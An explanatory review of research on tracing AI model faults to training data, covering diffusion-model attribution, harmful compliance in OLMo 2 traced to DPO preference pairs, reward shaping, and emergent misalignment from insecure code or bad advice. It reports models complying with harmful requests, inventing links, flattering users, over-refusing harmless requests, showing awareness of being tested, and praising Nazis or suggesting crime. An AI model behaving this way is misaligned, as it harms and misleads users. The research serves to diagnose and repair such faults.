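| Image | Components that train on it | Components left after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
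| E | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Without A, components 3 and 4 remain, and at least one of them trained on each of the other five images. This always works, because two different combinations of the same size cannot contain each other. With $n$ components, the scheme can handle up to

$$N_{\max} = \binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

images. Most of the ensembles in the first version of the study, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), had 22 components, which is enough for 705,432 images. Testing the removal of each of 50,000 images by retraining would take 50,001 models.

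Gifford describes the method as "absolute" in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). It is exact in the sense that no component trained on the removed image is still in use. But the remaining ensemble differs from one the researchers would have trained without that image, because it has half as many components and the balance among the other images has shifted. In the table, F was in the training data of half the components before A's removal and of all of them afterwards. A removed artwork may also still influence the output, because in the 2024 version the ensembles trained on artworks compressed images with a ready-made network that may have trained on some of the same artworks. For some of the ensembles trained on faces, the researchers avoided this by training their own compression network on separate photographs.

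### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford summarise all the possible removals in one number, the counterfactual radius of a generated picture $y$:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \; d(y, y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the picture generated without unit $i$ of the training data, and $d$ measures how much two pictures differ. A unit can be one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. The radius is the largest change that removing any single unit can cause, and a picture is unattributable if its radius is zero. Small numerical differences make an exact zero almost impossible in ordinary images, so the researchers treat attributability as a matter of degree.

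To test whether a generated image could stay exactly the same when training data was removed, the researchers trained an ensemble on handwritten digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever group of training digits they removed. According to the 2024 version, each removal took out about 316 of the 59,984 training digits but switched off only 2 of 20 components, far fewer than the usual half. The test therefore shows that unattributable outputs exist, but not how common they are in other models.

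### How the radius changes with more data

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included digits, clothing, celebrity faces and paintings. The average radius shrank as an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in data divided it by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, training set size explained 85% of the variation between ensembles when the researchers compared images pixel by pixel, and 59% when they used OpenCLIP, a network that compares what images depict.

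An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble generated a clearly different picture. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture closest to a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works changed it very little. However, these were the only two ensembles that treated an artist as a unit, and they used different art collections. The evidence about people is stronger because it compares smaller and larger training sets of celebrity photographs.

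Other things change when a training set grows, and the researchers tested several of them separately:

- One image is a smaller share of a larger set. To keep the share constant, they divided the digits into 96 units, so that a removal took out about 3 digits from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192. The radius still shrank.
- Most ensembles trained for a similar number of steps, so images in small sets came up more often. The radius also shrank when every image came up equally often, in a comparison of 10,627 faces with 162,770.
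- The result could depend on how $d$ measures difference. The 2024 version found no statistically significant trend on two of its five measures. The 2026 paper found decay on all four of the measures it used, but these did not include the one with the weakest trend in 2024.
- The decay could be a product of the ensembles. The researchers therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, using sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. For each set, they trained one model on all the digits and one without each digit in turn. The radius was smaller for the larger set.

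The last check is the most direct because it uses full retraining, but it covers only a fourfold increase in data, on very simple images.

### What could still cause a faulty picture

Suppose an image generator often draws hands with six fingers. If these pictures have small radii, deleting any one training photograph will not remove the extra finger, so it makes little sense to attribute the fault to the top-ranked photograph. Many photographs together may still cause it.

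In the constant-share test, Dai and Gifford removed a random mixture of digits, so the remaining digits could teach the model the same things. A group with shared content is harder to replace. In the 2024 version, they removed whole classes, such as every example of one digit, from ensembles and ordinary models. The models then generally produced the removed class less often, and the declines were similar for ablation and retraining.

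Much smaller groups can also matter. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) used a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, the researchers removed the 500 photographs with the highest estimated influence (0.42% of the data), retrained the model, and regenerated the picture from the same noise and prompt. The average squared difference from the original picture was 0.051 when they chose the photographs with their own method, 0.059 when they used a variant of TRAK, and 0.041 when they chose them at random. The figure for random removal stayed at about 0.04 even when they removed 4,000 photographs, so it probably reflects the randomness of retraining. Removing the 4,000 photographs that the TRAK variant ranked highest raised the difference to 0.078. The chosen groups therefore had a real effect, but at 500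 photographs it was small compared with the difference that retraining alone makes.

Adding up the scores of single training examples can misjudge a group's influence, so *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of a whole class or artistic style directly. It fine-tunes the trained model to remove the group's influence, then measures how much less probable the generated image has become. In comparisons with models retrained without each group, it identified the most important group more reliably than image similarity or single-example scores did. On a dataset with ten classes, it was about 100 times as fast as retraining.

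Replacing all the training images can also leave a picture almost unchanged. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of ordinary diffusion models on sets of celebrity faces with no photographs in common. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced their own training images. With 100,000 each, both models in a pair generated nearly identical new faces from the same noise. At that size, the picture depends on what the two sets have in common, such as how faces generally look, and on the network's own tendencies. To correct a fault with either of these causes, a developer would have to change the overall mix of the data or the design of the model.

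This independence has limits. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) also compared models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces, but started them from images with only a little noise. The outputs diverged, so the models' outputs match less closely in fine detail than in overall structure.

The shared noise also accounts for much of the similarity. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) used the face models from Kadkhodaie and colleagues and varied the fresh noise added at each step. The similarity of the resulting pictures, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, averaged 0.91 when the models shared this noise and 0.02 when they did not. Even two models trained on separate sets of only 500 butterfly images produced very similar pictures from the same noise. A small counterfactual radius therefore applies to one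 particular run of noise. But Dai and Gifford keep the noise fixed for both small and large training sets, so shared noise alone cannot explain why the radius shrinks.

### Memorised images and works with many copies

Some pictures from very large models depend on identifiable training images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. A small average radius doesn't rule out such cases, so a developer investigating one bad picture needs that picture's radius.

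Even then, the radius can miss a copy. It may be small if the training data contain many duplicates of the memorised image, since removing one leaves the others in place. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, the image-licensing specialist Paul Melcher objects that ablation removes one file, but the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions elsewhere in the data. Dai largely accepts the point. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, raised the case of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, and Dai replied that a model trained without any of Hockney's own works might still produce something like it from parodies and glimpses in other images.

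The same problem affects Dai and Gifford's test of attribution by resemblance. They matched each generated picture to the closest training image, removed that image's unit, and checked whether the regenerated picture was still closest to the same image. If it was, they counted the match as false, with a correction for changes that would have happened anyway:

$$\text{false attribution rate} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

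Here $p_1$ is the chance that the match survives removal of the matched unit, and $p_2$ is the chance that it survives removal of a random other unit. If these were 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the rate would be 75%. The measured rate rose as the training sets grew, which is good evidence that the closest image is often unnecessary. But if two similar paintings could each have produced the same result, the test would count both as unnecessary.

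Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy of this kind causes attribution decay. Large datasets repeat the same features in many images, so the rest of the data can make up for any one image that is missing. If so, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute, though they have not tested this. Someone tracing a fault might therefore group near-copies before any removal test.

The researchers also propose generating images until one has a low enough radius, which would guarantee that it is unattributable. According to MIT, Gifford thinks companies should use such methods to show that their outputs are not derived from individual people or works. But the guarantee would not rule out an image that the model had learned to produce from many copies of the same work.

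### Ordinary image generators and language models

Commercial image generators are not built as diffusion ensembles. The ensembles' images were similar in quality to those of single models trained on the same data, though blurrier when there was little data. However, Razafindralambo, Sun and Precioso (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, found that averaging generally improved diffusion models' training loss without consistently improving image quality. Averaging might also dilute an image that only some components had memorised, in which case a single model would have a larger radius for that image.

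The 2024 version compared ablation with retraining on sets of 384 digits. For each of 1,024 generated digits, the researchers listed the eight training images whose removal changed it most and the eight that looked most like it. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 digits with ablation and 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The overlap was therefore similar for both methods, but this doesn't show that ablation and retraining identified the same images as most influential.

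The trend probably holds for single models, since Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces produced very similar outputs. It is less certain how far the trend continues. Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an image to a single unit is practically impossible for current diffusion models, many of which train on far more images than the 162,770 in their largest set. This conclusion is an extrapolation, although all the evidence points in the same direction.

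It is not yet known whether language models show the same decay. Dai and Gifford think they probably do, because redundancy is a property of the data rather than the type of model. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence was spread over many passages, and the fact that some traits of OLMo 3 and Gemini survive data filtering. But language models also memorise rare texts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a small model that could reproduce a whole sequence of Japanese words from its first token, though the sequence was only one of about 260,000 training samples. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a text is repeated.

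The radius would also behave differently for text, because a language model must choose one token or another, while a diffusion model's picture can shift slightly. If the random choices are held fixed, a small change in probabilities will usually leave the answer unchanged. Occasionally it will change one token, and every later token may then differ. A training example with very little influence could therefore produce a large radius, so researchers would learn more by comparing the probabilities of whole answers.

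## Harmful compliance in OLMo 2, traced to preference pairs

Even if no single training example matters much, a developer can look for a group of examples that teach the same thing and retrain the model without them. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a safety fault in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

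### A fault that appeared during preference training

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refuses certain harmful requests. After preference training (DPO), it still refuses them when they stand alone, but often complies if the user adds an instruction about format, such as a word limit. The researchers call this instruction a distractor. In one example, a request for misinformation, the DPO model never complied without the word limit but complied in 95% of responses with it. The SFT model always refused, with or without the limit.

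To measure the fault, they took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, and an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, labeled each response as harmful or not. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply between the two versions. It also rose on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-weight model.

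Ai2 published the model from before and after DPO, so the researchers knew the fault appeared during DPO. They still had to find which of the 378,000 preference pairs contributed to it.

### From activations to a ranking of the training data

The method represents the change in the model and what the model learns from each training pair as directions in the same activation space. It then looks for pairs whose directions match that of the change.

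1. Grok 4, a language model from xAI, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions to each. The SFT and DPO models answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. The researchers kept the 150 requests that produced harmful answers only from the DPO model, and only with the instructions attached.
2. For each of the 150, they passed the SFT model's refusal and the DPO model's harmful answer through the SFT model and averaged the activations over each response. Subtracting the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer gives the behaviour difference vector.
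3. The mean of the 150 behaviour difference vectors is the probe.
4. For each preference pair, they computed a datapoint difference vector in the same way, subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
5. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

In symbols, if $h(y)$ is the average activation while the SFT model processes response $y$, then

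$$p = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\left[h(y_j^{\text{DPO}}) - h(y_j^{\text{SFT}})\right], \qquad d_i = h(y_i^{+}) - h(y_i^{-}), \qquad \text{score}_i = \frac{p \cdot d_i}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

where $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the accepted and rejected responses of pair $i$. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and $-1$ that they are opposite. Because DPO favours accepted responses, a pair with a high score should push the model in the direction it actually moved. All the texts pass through the same SFT model, which makes the vectors comparable.

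This avoids the gradients that influence functions need, but the two approaches are related. The Concept Influence method traces training data using a concept inside the model, such as a probe direction, instead of a single test example. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows mathematically that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of this method.

Before ranking the data, Xiao and Aranguri tested whether the probe captured the harmful compliance by adding its vector to the SFT model's activations while the model was answering. Harmful responses became much more common when the request had a distractor, but their rate hardly changed when it did not. Adding the vector can therefore produce the fault, though this doesn't show that training on the top-ranked pairs caused it.

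The scores ranged from 0.59 to $-0.63$. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude, sexual or mocking request and the rejected response refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal. Training on the dataset therefore encouraged both compliance and refusal. Some of the accepted refusals were excessive, such as declining to write a sarcastic complaint about a children's television show.

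The way Ai2 made the pairs may explain the contradiction. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave credit for following detailed instructions, a harmful answer that met every formatting requirement could outscore a refusal.

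### Comparison with an LLM judge and LESS

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of the accepted and rejected responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the difference between the two scores. Asking GPT-5-mini to consider instruction-following as well had no significant effect.

The other was LESS, which estimates influence from gradients. The researchers trained an adapter on a random 5% of the preference data and saved it at several points. For every pair in the full dataset, they computed the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the adapter's weights and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They did the same for 150 target pairs built from the probe's prompts, in which the harmful response was marked as accepted. A training pair ranks highly if its gradient resembles those of the target pairs,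 because a training step on it would also make the harmful responses more likely.

For each ranking, they removed varying numbers of pairs from the top, up to 30,000, and repeated DPO from the SFT model. The probe's ranking gave the largest reduction in harmful responses, 63% with 30,000 pairs removed. When they removed the fewest pairs, the LLM judge and LESS both did better than the probe. The probe is therefore better at finding a large group of contributing pairs, but a developer who wants to delete as little data as possible might prefer the LLM judge or LESS.

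Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU, or $30 at the researchers' rate. LESS took 128 H100-hours, about $320, and the LLM judge cost $500. But the probe's figure excludes the work of building it, which involves generating and scoring 3.2 million responses, 100 from each of two models to each of 8,000 requests, both with and without distractors. The LLM judge scored only about 756,000 responses to rank the dataset. LESS also depends on the work of building the probe because it used the same 150 prompts, while the judge needed only a written rubric. The probe is much cheaper only if the developer already has suitable prompts or can use the probe again.

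### Three repairs tested by retraining

All three repairs changed the preference data and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

| Repair | Fall in harmful responses | Share of the original rate left | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | 37% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | 22% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, and a small loss in mathematics |
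| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | 16% | No significant change in mathematics |

Filtering is the best test of the diagnosis because it changes only which pairs the model trains on. The researchers also removed random pairs as a control. The 63% fall in harmful compliance is therefore experimental evidence that the top-ranked pairs contributed to it as a group, though not that any particular pair mattered. The remaining harmful compliance could come from lower-ranked pairs or from tendencies the model acquired before DPO. Filtering does not always reduce a fault this much.

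Swapping the labels reduces harmful compliance more than removing the pairs does, because the same 30,000 pairs now reward refusal. Like the rewritten responses in Luo and colleagues' work on abstention, the swapped pairs train a new behaviour as well as no longer training the old one. The larger reduction is therefore evidence of a stronger repair, and doesn't mean that the pairs caused 78% of the harmful compliance. Xiao and Aranguri think the original labels were often wrong, but that is a matter of judgement for some of the top-ranked pairs, one of which asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A developer who swaps all the labels automatically will teach the model to refuse these requests too.

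To filter by source, the researchers calculated the percentage of each model's accepted responses that were among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest percentages. If the 20 source models contributed equally, this would discard about 37% of the dataset, whereas removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs discarded 8% and swapping their labels discarded nothing. Filtering by source may therefore have reduced harmful compliance more partly because it removed more data.

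The researchers repeated this for four rankings, and each gave a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour difference vectors, instead of by its match to their average. The experiment shows that a developer can remove most of the fault without finding the individual pairs responsible. Because the rankings disagreed, it doesn't establish that the four models in the most effective set were the main source of the fault.

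The evidence is also limited to one kind of prompt. The researchers found similar trends when they tried more varied formatting instructions, two at a time, but they used only ten prompts in that test.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

The researchers had to know about the fault before they could build the probe. They also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for, by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and grouping those whose vectors were similar. Some groups were related to harmful compliance, but the researchers do not claim that this method would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

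In June 2026, a larger Goodfire team that included Aranguri tried to find such problems before DPO begins. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studied the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data, then used the model's activations to examine the pairs.

The researchers mainly used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as religious subject matter or the wording of a refusal. The researchers put features that tend to be active together into 814 groups. They then measured whether each group's features appeared more often in accepted or rejected responses, to predict what DPO would strengthen or suppress.

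They then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures are better evidence of how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar prompts than on prompts unlike the training data.

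DPO can also change a trait in the opposite direction from what the difference between accepted and rejected responses would suggest. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026) found that the accepted responses showed more awareness of being tested than the rejected ones, yet the model showed less of it after DPO. One possible reason is that DPO reinforces whole answers, so a trait can decline because of other traits that occur with it.

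Goodfire's method found a safety problem like the one in OLMo 2. In some Dolci pairs, the user frames a harmful request as fiction, the accepted response complies, and the rejected response refuses. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests on standard tests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the study, reports the same effect for Tulu 3, an earlier Ai2 dataset that the team used with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. According to RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the Tulu 3 recipe also used GPT-4o to judge answers from a pool of models, so its judgments could have contributed to the problem in both Tulu 3 and OLMo 2.

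### Changing the reward instead of the data

Bhalla and colleagues describe preference training as maximising a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. DPO never calculates this reward separately, but its training rule implies one. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

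where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The reward is a single number, so it combines everything that distinguishes accepted responses from rejected ones, including accuracy, compliance and the use of bold text. If a probe or feature can measure an unwanted trait with a score $s(x,y)$, the developer can subtract that trait's contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$$

This is called reward shaping, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Suppose the labels imply a reward 2 points higher for complying with a harmful request than for refusing, and the compliant answer also scores 1.5 points higher on a measure of compliance. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference in reward shrinks to 0.5, so training pushes the model less towards compliance. With $\lambda = 2$, the difference becomes $-1$ and training favours the refusal, whereas filtering could only remove the push towards compliance.

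The researchers compared reward shaping with three other interventions:

- data filtering, applied either to whole examples or to the tokens that show the trait;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the trait during training, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit;
- activation steering, which adds the trait's direction to the activations during training for a similar purpose.

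### Planted goblins and the safety fix

To test these methods on a fault with a known cause, the researchers trained a model to bring up goblins, a reference to a real problem with ChatGPT. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to include goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they wrote new pairs in which the accepted response mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its responses to unrelated test questions. All four interventions greatly reduced these mentions. The interventions also worked on planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, although filtering tokens was less reliable for traits spread over a whole response.

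The researchers measured each planted trait's direction in activation space from separate examples written to show that trait. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the repairs work on a known fault than that the method can discover an unknown one.

In tests on four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, reward shaping worked best on the natural safety problem. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping much of the general improvement from DPO. This balance matters because the SFT models had refused too many harmless requests, so part of the shift towards compliance was desirable.

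A larger $\lambda$ could also make the model refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO. As with swapped labels, this would confirm that the repair works, but it would be weaker evidence about the cause than filtering, because the extra reward for refusal could counteract a tendency learned elsewhere.

The other methods were less successful. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of the results. They also tried steering the model towards refusal while it trained on accepted responses, but this weakened the refusal direction itself, apparently because the model learned to work around the steering. Applying the steering to the rejected responses worked better.

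### Invented links and flattery about physics

DPO on Dolci also made the model add many more web links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that almost all were invented. The best intervention reduced the number of links by a statistically significant amount, but not to the level before DPO.

Another cluster of pairs taught the model to praise users who proposed nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics. The best intervention lowered average praise, but by too little to rule out chance. General tests of flattery would have missed the problem, because the SFT model already scored high on them and DPO barely changed its scores. Using reward shaping to reduce flattery in general only returned it to roughly the SFT level, and a very large $\lambda$ reduced the model's accuracy.

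Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to the method's assumption that the reward is a sum of independent traits. Flattery about physics combines a way of responding with a subject, so suppressing it can affect other kinds of flattery or other answers about physics. An experiment on formatting showed the same problem more clearly, because a simple text search could check the results. When the researchers targeted one habit, such as bold text, the model also produced fewer tables, emojis and other decorations. Using features from the sparse autoencoder reduced these side effects, but also removed less of the targeted habit.

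Some causes may lie outside the preference data. One cluster contained requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The accepted responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. The researchers used a text search to remove such examples, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write this kind of fan fiction. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. They suspect that the model learned to write these scenes during SFT, and that preference pairs about other fan fiction were enough to strengthen the behavior. Repeating SFT without those examples would test this explanation.

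### Why the studies needed open models

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the techniques into Silico, a product for training and debugging models. Its account of the study invites readers to sign up. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per user per month for business customers. But outside researchers can check the work on Dolci, because the preference pairs are public.

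In a September 2026 article about the study, Ai2 lists what the researchers needed besides the finished model: the individual preference pairs, the checkpoints from between training stages, the training recipes and a standard set of evaluations. The researchers could use the pairs to trace a fault to particular examples, and the checkpoints showed when it appeared. The recipes let them change one part of the training and compare the result with Ai2's official model.

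## Emergent misalignment: finding the bad data and retraining the adapter

Emergent misalignment experiments are a cleaner test of attribution than OLMo 2's harmful compliance, because researchers add the bad data themselves and can check whether a method finds it. Xiao and Aranguri did not know in advance which preference pairs caused OLMo 2's behavior.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The misalignment is called "emergent" because the training data contained no examples of these behaviors.

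The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code passed the test, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The fault therefore depends on both the insecure code and the request that comes with it.

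Training on bad advice has the same effect, often more strongly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

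An ordinary influence function starts from one test answer, which usually contains much that is unrelated to the fault. *Concept Influence* (February 2026) describes a model that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws. The influence function gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

The researchers therefore replaced the test loss with a measure of the trait itself. Let $a_\ell(x, \theta)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction that represents the trait. The strength of the trait is

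$$f_v(x, \theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x, \theta)$$

and, up to a sign convention, the score of training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This estimates how much extra weight on $z$ would change the strength of the trait. For a trait the researchers called "evil", $v$ was a persona vector, a direction that represents a character trait. The method still needs test inputs, and the researchers used the fine-tuned model's worst answers. The wording of those answers now matters only through its effect on the trait. For the answer about revenge, the top groups were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

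Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes, the same as with an ordinary influence function. Two shortcuts drop the gradients and the Hessian. The simpler one takes the dot product of $v$ with the activations for each training example, and took 57 seconds. The other first subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given anyway, and took 142 seconds.

To test the rankings, the researchers trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had an LLM judge score the new model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the score substantially on every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better than the other methods. The shortcuts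 were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but on the maths mistakes the simpler shortcut sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The order of the methods also differed for other traits and models. For flattery, the shortcut with the subtraction worked best on two datasets.

The simpler shortcut did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training it on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8.

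Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of a planted dataset could give a worse model than training on all of it. With insecure code, the evil score was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high with the selected examples. The researchers conclude that a small fraction of examples can dominate misalignment. However, half of the full dataset was harmless, so a selection with fewer harmless examples would probably make the model worse even if all the harmful examples had equal effects. Testing whether their effects are equal requires a dataset in which every example is harmful.

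### Some bad advice does more damage

In September, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues ran this experiment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and repeated this with advice about cars and education.

To estimate influence, they sampled ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions and had a judge score them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. This contrasts worse answers with better ones and leaves out what all the answers share, such as being in English. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful requests and responses. They trained 12 models for each choice of what to remove, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

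| Career advice removed (20% of the examples) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Highest estimated influence | About 40% |
| Lowest estimated influence | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Bad examples therefore differ in their effects, and influence scores predict the differences, even between the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence and trained separate models on each tenth, the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. Part of the gap arose because some models learned the bad advice itself less well. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on a little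 less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

Filtering out the worst examples did little to repair the model, though. Training on the remaining four fifths still produced a misalignment rate of 40%, and a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the same rate as the full dataset. A developer would have to find nearly all the bad advice to remove the fault by filtering.

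A method can also be better at recognising bad advice without being better at predicting its effect. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. But filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

The most influential examples differed between models. The researchers repeated the work on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, and in each one, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car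 advice, and sometimes negative for the other two subjects.

The researchers also could not say what makes an example influential. An LLM judge rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the user's vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. An example's length and training loss were weak predictors of its influence.

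### How small an adapter can carry the fault

Another approach is to look for the fault in the trained weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues tried to produce emergent misalignment with as small a change as possible. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Turner's team succeeded in models with only half a billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter holds one number for each row of the matrix and one for each column. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but also removes anything useful it learned.

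In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction to remove instead. They built it much as Xiao and Aranguri built their probe, from a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the direction to the original model's activations made that model misbehave. Ablating it improved the behavior of several misaligned models, including some trained on different data from the model used to find the direction. Misalignment caused by different training data therefore depends partly on the same direction.

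In larger models, ablation removes only part of the fault. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ablated the direction in Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning on openly harmful advice, misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. Steering the model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% without steering to 28%, and in the 7-billion-weight version from about 24% to 50%. Steering away from random directions caused no such rise.

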